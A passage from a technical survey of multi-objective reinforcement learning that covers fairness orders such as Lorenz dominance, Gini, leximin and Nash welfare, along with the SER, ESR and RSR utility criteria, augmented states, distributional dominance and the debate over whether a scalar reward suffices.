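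This construction has little practical use. Writing down the function requires solving the problem first, and a learner would receive no sign of progress because almost every policy scores zero. For lexicographic preferences, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on the first objective is a better choice, but how large the weight must be depends on the problem. In the one-state example with an extra action worth $(29.9,1000)$, the weight on the first objective must be more than 10,000 times the weight on the second for $(30,0)$ to score higher.

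### Objectives that stand for people

Sometimes each objective measures how well a different person fares. Mertens and colleagues describe a company with three employees who share three daily tasks involving toxic substances. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. Apart from random noise, an employee's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill level.

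The total dose is lowest when the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled the least toxic. The doses are then 17.5, 10 and 8, or 35.5 in all. The company can give all three employees the same average dose of about 13.5 by rotating the tasks in suitable proportions, but this raises the total to 40.6. A weighted sum with equal weights depends only on the total, so minimizing it always leads to the fixed assignment.

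Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, start from the transfer principle of welfare economics. Under this principle, moving part of the difference between two people from the one with more to the one with less is an improvement. For example, $(10,10)$ is better than $(14,6)$. Combined with Pareto dominance, the principle also ranks vectors with different totals. Transferring 1 within $(12,9)$ gives the better vector $(11,10)$, which $(11,11)$ dominates, so $(11,11)$ is better than $(12,9)$.

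The comparisons that follow from these two principles are exactly those of Lorenz dominance, which compares running totals. If $v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$ are the sorted components, the Lorenz vector is

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \bigl(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(n)}\bigr),$$

and $\mathbf{u}$ Lorenz-dominates $\mathbf{v}$ if $L(\mathbf{u})$ Pareto-dominates $L(\mathbf{v})$. The order assumes that the objectives share a common unit and that it does not matter who gets which amount.

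In the one-state example, $(30,0)$ and $(0,30)$ both have the Lorenz vector $(0,30)$, and $(10,10)$ has $(10,20)$. The Lorenz vector of $(15,15)$ is $(15,30)$, so $(15,15)$ Lorenz-dominates the value vectors of all three constant policies. It also Lorenz-dominates every other point on the edge between $(30,0)$ and $(0,30)$. The Pareto front contains the whole edge, but $(15,15)$ is the only Lorenz-optimal vector.

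In the employees' case, with doses counted as losses, the fixed assignment has the Lorenz vector $(-17.5,-27.5,-35.5)$ and the equal rotation has about $(-13.5,-27.1,-40.6)$. Rotation is better on the first two components but worse on the third, the total, so neither Lorenz-dominates the other.

### Computing Lorenz-optimal policies

Because Lorenz dominance does not survive backups, Perny and colleagues also work with occupancy measures. They divide the space of Lorenz vectors into cells and use a linear programme to test whether any policy reaches the lower corner of a cell. Sorting is not a linear operation, but the sum of the $k$ smallest components equals

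$$\max_t\Bigl(kt - \sum_i \max(0,\,t - V_i)\Bigr).$$

For $\mathbf{V}=(10,4,7)$ and $k=2$, $t=7$ is optimal and gives $14-3=11$, the sum of 4 and 7. A linear programme can represent this formula with a few extra variables. If only deterministic policies are acceptable, the programme also needs variables restricted to 0 or 1, which makes it much harder to solve in the worst case.

For every Lorenz-optimal vector, the resulting set contains a policy whose Lorenz vector is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ on each component. On random problems with 50 states, five actions and three objectives, the method took 4.8 seconds for $\varepsilon=0.1$, compared with 169 seconds for approximating the Pareto front and then filtering it.

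The fairness assumption narrows the choice more in some problems than in others. In one family of problems with deterministic policies, the Pareto front doubles in size with each additional state, but only two vectors are Lorenz-optimal, and they differ only in the order of their components. In a slightly different family, the number of Lorenz-optimal vectors also doubles with each state, but approximation still helps. For a problem with $2^{30}$ Lorenz-optimal vectors, a grid-based approximation covered them all to within 10% with nine policies, whereas the same kind of approximation needed 194 for the Pareto front.

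With many objectives, Pareto dominance rules out very few policies, since a policy that is the best for just one person is never dominated. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Lorenz dominance to decide which policies a learning agent should keep. It also introduces λ-Lorenz dominance, with a parameter for how strongly the user cares about fairness. On large transport-planning problems based on Xi'an and Amsterdam, the method outperformed common multi-objective algorithms, especially when there were many objectives.

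### Gini, leximin and Nash welfare

Three total orders agree with Lorenz dominance and also rank the pairs of value vectors that it cannot. Perny and colleagues caution that using a specific measure of fairness requires precise information about what the user wants, and the three orders rest on different assumptions.

The generalised Gini index is a weighted sum of the sorted components, with the largest weight on the person who has least:

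$$G_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{k} w_k\,v_{(k)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0 .$$

Using the index requires the user to specify how much more a unit is worth to someone worse off. The index is a positively weighted sum of the Lorenz components, so it can be maximised with a single linear programme, using the formula for the $k$ smallest components. When all the ideal values are equal, maximising the index is the same as minimising ordered weighted regret. For the employees, weights of $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac16$ slightly favour the fixed assignment over equal doses ($-13.4$ against $-13.5$), but weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 favour equal doses ($-13.5$ against $-14.3$).

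Leximin ranks policies by how well off the worst-off person is, then breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. This rule assumes that no gain to others can justify a loss to the worst-off person. The agent can find the best policy by solving a series of linear programmes. It maximises the smallest value, fixes the objectives that cannot rise any further, and then maximises the smallest of the rest. In the employees' case, the leximin choice is equal doses, because no rota brings the highest dose below 13.5.

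Nash welfare is the product of the values, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, so the conditional gradient method above applies to it directly. The table compares the orders in the one-state example, with Gini weights of two thirds and one third:

| Value vector | Lorenz vector | Gini index | Smaller value | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0) | (0, 30) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 30) | (0, 30) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
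| (10, 10) | (10, 20) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| (20, 10) | (10, 30) | 13.3 | 10 | 200 |
| (15, 15) | (15, 30) | 15 | 15 | 225 |

$(15,15)$ ranks first in every column. $(20,10)$ and $(10,10)$ have the same smaller value, but leximin ranks $(20,10)$ higher because its second-smallest value is 20 rather than 10. All these orders compare averages, so under them a single coin toss that gives one person everything counts as no less fair than an equal division.

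Unlike the other orders, Nash welfare ranks policies the same way whatever units each objective is measured in. Suppose we measure the second objective in units ten times smaller, so that its values are ten times larger. Maximin then takes $a_1$ about 91% of the time, because that equalises the two values at 27.3. Nash welfare still divides the actions equally, because multiplying one objective's values by a constant multiplies every policy's product by the same constant. Nash welfare is therefore useful when people's rewards have no common unit.

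However, it needs positive values and a meaningful zero point. To apply it to the employees, the company must choose a reference dose and measure how far each person stays below it. With a reference dose of 20, the fixed assignment scores higher than equal doses, 300 to about 269. With a reference dose of 18, equal doses score higher, 88 to 40.

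## Applying utility before or after averaging over outcomes

The fairness orders in the previous section compare average returns, so under them, a coin toss that gives everything to one of two people is no worse than an equal division. Someone who will experience only one outcome of the toss may disagree. A user with a non-linear utility function therefore has to decide whether to apply it to the average return, the return of each run, or the reward at each step. This choice can change which policy is optimal and how much the agent has to remember.

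### Three criteria

Let $\mathbf{G}=\sum_{k}\gamma^k\mathbf{r}_{k+1}$ be the return vector of a single run, so that the value vector is $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$. The three criteria are:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$.
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): $\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_k\gamma^k u(\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\bigr]$.

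For a weighted sum, as before, all three are equal.

The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues uses commuting to explain SER and ESR. If an employer is flexible, an early arrival on one day can make up for a late one on another, so the commuter should optimise SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should optimise ESR. For RSR, Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many gentle bumps are less dangerous than one violent crash with the same total force.

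In the one-state example, let the utility be the smaller component:

| Policy | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $a_3$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin once, then always take $a_1$ or always $a_2$ | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Toss a coin between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at every step | 0 | about 12.2 | 15 |
| Follow the balanced sequence of $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Under RSR, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have zero utility because one component of each reward is zero, so the agent always takes $a_3$. Under SER, all three ways of dividing the time between $a_1$ and $a_2$ are optimal. Under ESR, the single coin toss has zero utility because every run ends with $(30,0)$ or $(0,30)$. Repeated tosses do better, but in a typical run each component differs from 15 by about 2.8. The balanced sequence from the section on the Pareto order returns $(15,15)$ every time, and no policy can do better because the two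 components of a return never add up to more than 30.

For any concave utility function, a policy's ESR score is at most its SER score. But Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that an algorithm for SER guarantees nothing about ESR. For example, the single coin toss is optimal under SER but has an ESR score of zero.

A convex utility function can favour risk. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries under $u(\mathbf{x})=x_1^2+x_2^2$. The first gives $(4,3)$ or $(2,3)$ with equal probability. The second gives $(1,3)$ with probability 0.9 and $(10,2)$ otherwise. The first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to about 12, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because the rare $(10,2)$ has a utility of 104.

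### Independence returns, but value vectors are no longer enough

ESR is ordinary expected utility with return vectors as the outcomes, so its ranking of return distributions satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. The ESR score of a mixture policy is the weighted average of the scores of the policies it mixes, so randomising never beats the best of them. SER with a non-linear utility function can violate independence, which is why a mixture can score higher than every policy in it. However, according to Mertens and colleagues, SER can in theory express every ranking of policies that ESR can.

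The drawback of ESR is that a policy's value vector does not determine its score. The last three policies in the table all have the value vector $(15,15)$, but their ESR scores range from 0 to 15. A backup that stores only average future rewards therefore discards information needed to compute the ESR score.

Memory can make up for this, as in the earlier example from Roijers and colleagues, in which an agent that maximises the smaller component has collected $(5,0)$ or $(3,3)$ with equal probability and then chooses between $(4,4)$ and $(0,5)$:

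| Rule | Return after (5, 0) | Return after (3, 3) | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose (4, 4) | (9, 4) | (7, 7) | 5.5 |
| Always choose (0, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 8) | 4 |
| Choose (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (7, 7) | 6 |

The memoryless fair coin toss matched the rule with memory under SER, but its ESR score is only 4.75, and no memoryless rule can score more than 5.5 under ESR.

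### The augmented state

The augmented state combines the current state with the rewards collected so far. Peng and colleagues prove that for a problem with a fixed number of steps $H$, a Bellman equation holds again if the agent also keeps track of the time. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the discounted reward collected so far and $t$ the number of steps left. Then $V(s,\mathbf{c},0)=u(\mathbf{c})$, and for $t>0$

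$$V(s,\mathbf{c},t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V\bigl(s',\ \mathbf{c}+\gamma^{H-t}\mathbf{R}(s,a),\ t-1\bigr).$$

The utility function appears only at the end, when $\mathbf{c}$ is the complete return. Before that, each backup averages ordinary numbers.

Their taxi example shows why the time matters. At each step, a taxi can give a ride in its current neighbourhood or drive empty to the other one, and rides in the two neighbourhoods count as separate objectives. Suppose the utility is $\sqrt{G_1}+\sqrt{G_2}$, with no discounting, and the taxi is in the first neighbourhood and has given one ride there. With two steps left, it should drive to the second neighbourhood and give a ride there, because $(1,1)$ has utility 2 and $(3,0)$ has utility 1.73. With one step left, it should give another ride in the first neighbourhood, because it has no time to give one in the second.

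An agent can also turn ESR into a standard scalar problem by paying itself the change in utility at each step,

$$u(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{r})-u(\mathbf{c}).$$

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward for problems without discounting. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole return, apart from the constant $u(\mathbf{0})$, so any single-objective algorithm can maximise that utility on the augmented states. If the agent in the one-state example takes $a_1$ and then $a_2$, the smaller component of its accumulated return goes from 0 to 0 to 3, so it receives 0 and then 3. Earlier methods gave the whole utility as a single reward at the end of the run, which gives a learner less guidance before then.

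The drawback is a much larger set of states. Without discounting, 20 steps in the one-state example can lead to 231 different totals. With $\gamma=0.9$, every sequence of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has its own total, so there are more than a million totals after 20 steps.

### An approximation with a guarantee

Peng and colleagues keep the number of augmented states down by rounding each component of $\mathbf{c}$ down to a multiple of $\alpha$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $d$ objectives, the running time of their algorithm, reward-aware value iteration, is of order

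$$|S|^2\,|A|\,\Bigl(\frac{H}{\alpha}\Bigr)^d.$$

Their main theorem specifies how fine the grid must be. Suppose that changing a return by less than $\delta$ in total across the objectives always changes its utility by less than $\varepsilon$. Then setting $\alpha=\delta/(Hd)$ gives a policy whose ESR score is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and steps but exponential in the number of objectives. For agents that don't know the transition probabilities, they combine the algorithm with an exploration method and obtain a similar guarantee.

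The theorem requires a utility function without jumps, so it doesn't cover a user who scores a run as 1 if it meets a threshold and 0 otherwise. It also assumes that each action in a state has a fixed reward, because the average of a random reward is not enough to calculate expected utility when the utility function is non-linear.

The theorem can require a very large grid. If utility is the smaller component of the total, $\delta=\varepsilon$. With two objectives, 100 steps and an allowed error of 1, $\alpha$ is then 1/200, which gives about 400 million possible totals for each state. Peng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the number to about 10,000. They report that the algorithm ran about 560 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary processor.

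They tested it on a taxi that serves two to five queues of passengers in 100 steps, and compared it with four other methods. When the utility was the geometric mean of the objectives, it scored 7.56 with two queues, against 6.41 for the next best method, and 2.31 with five queues, against 1.18. When the utility was the smaller objective, it scored 3.00 with two queues, against 4.07 for a method that takes turns between the best policy for each queue. An exact solver cannot score below another method on the utility it maximizes, but the theorem did not cover these runs because their grid was too coarse.

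### Expected utility policy gradient

When the augmented states are too many to list, the agent can adjust a parameterised policy directly. Expected utility policy gradient, which Roijers and others introduced in 2018, adapts the classic REINFORCE algorithm to ESR. For a policy with parameters $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k,\mathbf{c}_k)\Bigr].$$

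The agent plays a whole episode, calculates the utility of the complete return, and changes the probabilities of the actions it took in proportion to that utility. It can compute $u(\mathbf{G})$ from a single episode, so it does not need the estimate of the value vector that SER requires. But the same number is the feedback for every action in the episode, so the updates are noisy, and the method may converge to a policy that is only locally optimal.

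Memory helps less under SER than under ESR. Ding and colleagues explain that if rewards are random, a learner seeking a deterministic policy for SER has to add up the expected rewards of its past steps rather than the rewards it received, because good luck in one run doesn't change the average over all runs. If transitions are random too, the best action under SER also depends on what the policy collects in runs that reach other states, as in the two-room example, whereas under ESR it doesn't depend on other runs.

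### Rewards after deployment

Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent whose policy depends on the augmented state still needs rewards after it has finished learning, because it has to keep its running total of rewards up to date. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, argue that researchers had overlooked this.

In a video game, the rewards remain available after training. The designers of a robot that folds clothes or handles liquids may need thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers to calculate the rewards during training. They can remove this equipment after training a single-objective robot, but a robot with an augmented state would lose part of its input. The same happens if a sensor fails, or if the designers trained the robot in a simulator and calculated rewards from variables that nobody can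 measure in the real world.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards. This is easier than most reward modelling, because the true rewards are available as examples during training. The prediction is only an average, however, and for ESR the average may hide what the agent needs to know. In their example, the utility is again the smaller component, and the agent first chooses between two routes:

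- The first route pays $(4,0)$ or $(0,4)$ with equal probability, and then lets the agent choose one of the same two rewards. An agent that sees its first reward can choose the other one and always finish with $(4,4)$.
- The second route can give a total of $(3,3)$ every time.

When the agent has the true rewards, the first route is worth 4. A reward model predicts $(2,2)$ for that route's first step regardless of the outcome, so an agent using it picks the wrong second reward half the time and averages 2. That agent should take the second route, which is worth 3. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if true rewards will be unavailable after deployment, the agent should train with predicted rewards from the start.

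The problem is therefore most serious when rewards are random or depend on something the agent cannot observe. If each state and action has a fixed, known reward, as Peng and colleagues assume, the agent can calculate its total reward itself. In the one-state example, it can follow the balanced sequence without feedback.

### Three employees and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that a problem may need all three criteria at once. A toxic substance can harm a person through a large dose in one day, a large total over a month, or a high average over years. They return to the company whose three employees share three toxic tasks and test what a learning agent does under each criterion.

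Each day, the agent chooses one of the six ways to assign the tasks, and an episode lasts 30 days. Daily doses include random noise, and there is no discounting. Two utility functions give each employee a score between 0 and 1 and add up the three scores. For a daily dose $x$ and a monthly dose $y$, the scores are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.5(x-25)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{0.02(y-400)}}.$$

An employee's score is close to 1 when the dose is well below the limit of 25 or 400, one half at the limit, and close to 0 well above it. RSR uses the daily function. ESR applies the monthly function to each month's doses, and SER applies it to the average monthly doses. The combined criterion divides the daily utility by 30 to get an average, then multiplies it by the ESR and SER results.

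Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each criterion and trained each with three random seeds:

| Criterion | Algorithm | What the learned policy did |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | Deep Q-network on the daily utility | Rarely switched, and kept employees on the tasks that matched their skill |
| ESR | Expected utility policy gradient | Switched tasks so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, and sometimes exceeded the daily limit |
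| SER | PPO with the utility applied to its value estimates | Rotated the two more skilled employees to keep them below 400, and sacrificed the third |
| Combined | Natural evolution strategy | Put the least skilled employee on the most toxic task even more often |

An evolution strategy tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well. It was chosen because the other algorithms each apply utility over a different period and cannot simply be merged.

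They interpret the sacrifice of the third employee as a sign that the problem is too hard and the company needs more staff or better protection. In their view, the company might not notice this if it looked only at ESR or RSR. No rota can keep everyone within the limit, since the highest monthly dose is always at least about 406, ignoring the noise. But the company can work this out from the doses alone, whichever criterion it uses. The schedule that matches tasks to skill doesn't keep everyone safe either, since it gives the most skilled employee about 525 a month.

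The experiment is weaker evidence that the criteria themselves caused the differences between the policies. Two simple schedules can serve as a check. One never changes the tasks that match the employees' skills. The other always gives the least skilled employee the most toxic task, the most skilled the second most toxic, and the remaining employee the least toxic. Without noise, a fixed schedule produces the same doses every month, so its ESR and SER scores are equal:

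| Fixed schedule | Average daily utility | Monthly utility (ESR and SER) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks matched to skill | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Least skilled on the most toxic task | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

The policy learned under ESR kept all three employees near 400, where each contributes about one half, so it scores about 1.5. Both fixed schedules score higher under ESR, so the difference between the fair ESR policy and the unfair SER policy probably comes from the learning algorithms. The evolution strategy also seems to have missed a better policy, because the combined criterion favours matching tasks to skill, and the strategy mostly did the opposite. Three seeds per algorithm can show some variation between runs, but they cannot correct for an algorithm that tends to converge to a poor policy.

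The timescale still matters with perfect optimisation, because the daily utility favours matching tasks to skill, while the monthly utility slightly favours the sacrifice. The preference for the sacrifice also depends on the shape of the utility function, which is almost flat far above the limit. Once an employee's monthly dose reaches 1,680, as in the second schedule, further exposure barely lowers utility. A function that penalised every extra unit at least as heavily as the one before would not reward the sacrifice.

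### Combining the criteria

Mertens and colleagues describe the combination of timescales as a gap in the literature. Kim and colleagues had partly filled it earlier the same year with objectives of the form

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{G})]\bigr).$$

The function $\mathbf{f}$ turns each run's return into one or more utilities, and $g$ combines their averages. The objective is SER if $\mathbf{f}$ leaves the return unchanged, and ESR if $g$ adds up the averages. When both are non-linear, a user can, for example, get less utility from each extra unit of return in a run and still want the average utilities to be balanced.

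They use a two-step problem to show how far SER and ESR can diverge. The utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two objectives, so it ranks return vectors by the product of their components. The action optimal under ESR always gives a product of 16. Tossing a coin between the other two actions gives a product of 9 in every run, but the average return has a product of 25, so the coin toss is optimal under SER.

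To optimise the general form, Kim and colleagues first apply the step-by-step reward from above to each component of $\mathbf{f}$. The averages are then linear in the occupancy measure over augmented states. If $g$ is concave, maximising it is a convex optimisation problem, as it was for SER on the original states. Their algorithm, AETDICE, learns from a fixed dataset. It estimates how often a good policy would visit each augmented state and action relative to the data, and penalises policies that differ too much from the recorded behaviour.

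The combined criterion for the three employees almost fits this form, since the daily utility can serve as an additional reward component. But AETDICE requires a concave $g$, and the monthly utility is not concave above its limit, so the convex optimisation doesn't cover that example without changes.

### From value vectors to return distributions

All these methods require a known utility function. If we know only that the user wants more of each objective, we can compute the Pareto front for SER, but this front may leave out the best policy for ESR. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two. Treatment A gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ with equal probability, and treatment B always gives $(0.45,0.45)$. The average of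 A is $(0.5,0.5)$, which dominates B, even though A's expected utility is 0 and B's is about 0.2.

To avoid discarding B, the agent has to compare whole distributions. With one objective, the standard method is first-order stochastic dominance. Let $F_X(z)$ be the probability that $X$ is at most $z$. Then $X$ dominates $Y$ if

$$F_X(z)\le F_Y(z)\quad\text{for every } z,$$

so that $X$ is never more likely to fall at or below any given level. In that case, everyone with an increasing utility function gets at least as much expected utility from $X$. For vectors, $F_{\mathbf{X}}(\mathbf{v})$ is the probability that every component of $\mathbf{X}$ is at most the corresponding component of $\mathbf{v}$, and the definition is otherwise the same.

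Hayes and colleagues also require the inequality to be strict for at least one $\mathbf{v}$, and call the result ESR dominance. The ESR set contains every policy that no other policy ESR-dominates. One of their examples has five vaccines, rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. The third has the highest average on both, $(3.8,3.5)$, so only it is on the Pareto front. The ESR set also contains the first, which averages $(3.7,1.85)$. A cautious traveller might prefer the first vaccine because its safety rating is never below 2, whereas the third has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1.

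The learning algorithm counts how often each option produces each return and adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It found the correct set after about 120,000 trials in the vaccine problem and about 100,000 in another problem with five options. Both problems consist of a single choice, so they do not test whether the method works for sequences of decisions.

### The distributional undominated set

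Röpke and colleagues strengthen the definition. One return distribution distributionally dominates another if it dominates it in the first-order sense for vectors and also strictly dominates it on at least one objective considered separately. The distributional undominated set contains the policies that no other policy dominates in this way.

This kind of dominance implies Pareto dominance between the average returns, so the set contains the whole Pareto front. It therefore covers SER for every strictly increasing utility function. For ESR, the theorem with two objectives requires in addition that

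$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\le 0.$$

This means an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when the other objective is high than when it is low. Röpke and colleagues call such users multivariate risk-averse. They prefer an even chance of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ to an even chance of $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$, although each objective has the same distribution in both lotteries.

Users who want balance within each run often have the opposite preference. The product in the patient's example violates the condition because its mixed second derivative is 1, and a utility equal to the smaller component violates it too. Suppose one lottery gives $(11,0)$ or $(0,11)$ and another gives $(10,10)$ or $(0,0)$, with equal probabilities in each. The first distributionally dominates the second, so the set excludes the second. But someone whose utility is the smaller component gets 0 from the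 first and 5 on average from the second. Treatment B stays in the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The claim that the set contains all optimal policies under both SER and ESR is therefore too strong without the condition.

The same applies to ESR dominance, which Hayes and colleagues state for all increasing utility functions although their proof uses the condition. They treat this test as interchangeable with a second one, based on the probability that a return exceeds $\mathbf{v}$ on both objectives, but the two tests are not equivalent for vectors. In the last example, the second lottery exceeds $(5,5)$ half the time and the first never does, so the first lottery doesn't dominate under the second test. For non-negative returns, the expected value of the smaller component is the integral over $z$ of the probability that both components exceed $z$, so the second test is the right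 one for users who care about the smaller component.

The product and the sum of logarithms rank positive value vectors identically under SER but not under ESR, where only the sum of logarithms satisfies the condition.

### Computing the sets

Röpke and colleagues extend Pareto Q-learning to store sets of return distributions instead of sets of vectors. Their algorithm, DIMOQ, first estimates the transition probabilities from random walks. Its backup then takes every combination of one distribution from each possible next state, averages each combination over the next states, adds the immediate reward, and discards the dominated results. Discarding them is safe for this order because averaging over next states and adding the same reward to both distributions preserve dominance.

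A second step reduces the result to the convex distributional undominated set, which leaves out any policy that a mixture of others dominates. A linear programme tests each distribution by searching for weights that give a mixture of the others an $F$ at least as low everywhere. If a mixture dominates a policy, every multivariate risk-averse user prefers some policy in the mixture to the dominated one, so removing it leaves none of these users worse off under ESR. The smaller set is not guaranteed to contain the whole Pareto front, although it did in all the experiments.

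The sets can grow very quickly, so Röpke and colleagues rounded the distributions to three decimals and merged similar ones when a set exceeded a limit of 10 to 20. They tested the algorithm on random problems with two objectives, using five problems of each size. The last three columns show how much of the distributional undominated set belongs to each smaller set:

| States, actions, steps | Average time | Distributional undominated set | Convex version | Pareto front | Convex hull |
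|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 | 1 min 21 s | 13 policies | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10, 3, 5 | 1 h 49 min | 372 policies | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15, 4, 7 | 17 h 1 min | 639 policies | 53% | 3% | 1% |

The merging makes these sizes approximate. In the largest problems, a user who will run the policy many times chooses among roughly 20 policies on the Pareto front. A risk-averse user who will run it once chooses among more than 300, even after the second round of pruning, and each option is a probability distribution rather than a pair of numbers.

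## Whether a single scalar reward could replace the vector

Every order on value vectors except the weighted sum makes the agent's problem harder. The agent may need sets of vectors, random choices, a memory of past rewards or special rules for ties. If a scalar reward led to the same behaviour, a designer could use ordinary Q-learning instead.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. This is the reward hypothesis. As an argument against vectors, it has two premises:

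1. Whatever people want, they can rank policies by giving each policy a single number.
2. That number is the expected sum, possibly discounted, of Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

If both are true, every multi-objective problem has an equivalent scalar one, and vectors are at most a convenience.

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that a scalar reward can express a goal, that people can specify this reward, and that an algorithm can learn from it. The two premises concern only the first claim.

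### "Reward is enough" and the reply

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. Earlier Go programs had separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, which researchers struggled to combine. AlphaZero learned all these skills from one signal and discovered new openings. The paper also argues that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk.

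"Reward is enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from Sutton's, which is about the goals that rewards can represent. Its own hypothesis is about the abilities that result from pursuing any one such goal. AlphaZero is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills, but it doesn't test whether one reward can represent a user's trade-offs, since winning is a single objective.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that vectors are the more general case. A scalar is a vector with one component, so a method for vectors also solves scalar problems, but the reverse is not true. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when the user's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined reward has no information about the reward's components.

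They also point out that evolution selects for reproduction alone but has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. The brain assigns food a higher value when the animal is hungry, so there is no fixed exchange rate between the drives.

This last point does not rule out a scalar reward. If the state includes hunger, a single reward function can assign a higher reward to food when the animal is hungry. Some utility functions have no optimal policy, so Vamplew and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that multi-objective methods can directly optimise any measure of utility.

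### The exact conditions

The first premise excludes the Pareto order, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked, and the lexicographic order, which no numerical function represents. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values.

The second premise is more demanding. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions for preferences over probability distributions of finite histories. These preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t\cdot A$ be the distribution $A$ with $t$ placed before every history. The fifth axiom requires a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

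$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means that the two sides tie. In terms of utility, this is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr).$$

Adding the same first step $t$ to every history $h$ must therefore multiply the strength of every preference by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step.

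ESR with a non-linear utility function satisfies the first four axioms but can violate the fifth. If the utility of a run in the one-state example is its smaller component, then taking either $a_1$ or $a_2$ once has utility 0. After a first step of $a_1$, taking $a_1$ again gives $(5.7,0)$, which has utility 0, while taking $a_2$ gives $(3,2.7)$, which has utility 2.7. The difference in utility between the two actions is therefore 0 without the first step and 2.7 after it, and no factor can scale 0 to 2.7.

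The designer can still give the agent the change in utility as its reward at each step, as with the augmented state. Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the hypothesis trivially true under the first four axioms, but the reward then depends on the whole history. The definitions of Silver and colleagues allow such rewards, because they treat the reward as an observation and let the environment use the full history to produce each observation. The disagreement over ESR is therefore partly about what counts as a reward.

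This remedy does not work for SER with a non-linear utility function that violates independence. The user can still give each policy a number, $u(\mathbf{V}^\pi)$, but that number is not an average over runs.

### Orders that no Markov reward reproduces

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a scalar Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a given multi-objective order only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives that ranking. The result assumes that the states, actions, transitions and discount factor stay the same.

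The value of a policy under any scalar reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure. Any order on value vectors ties two policies with the same vector, so a scalar reward that reproduces the order must give them the same value. The scalar value therefore depends on the occupancy measure only through the value vector, and because it is linear, it must be a weighted sum of that vector's components, plus a constant.

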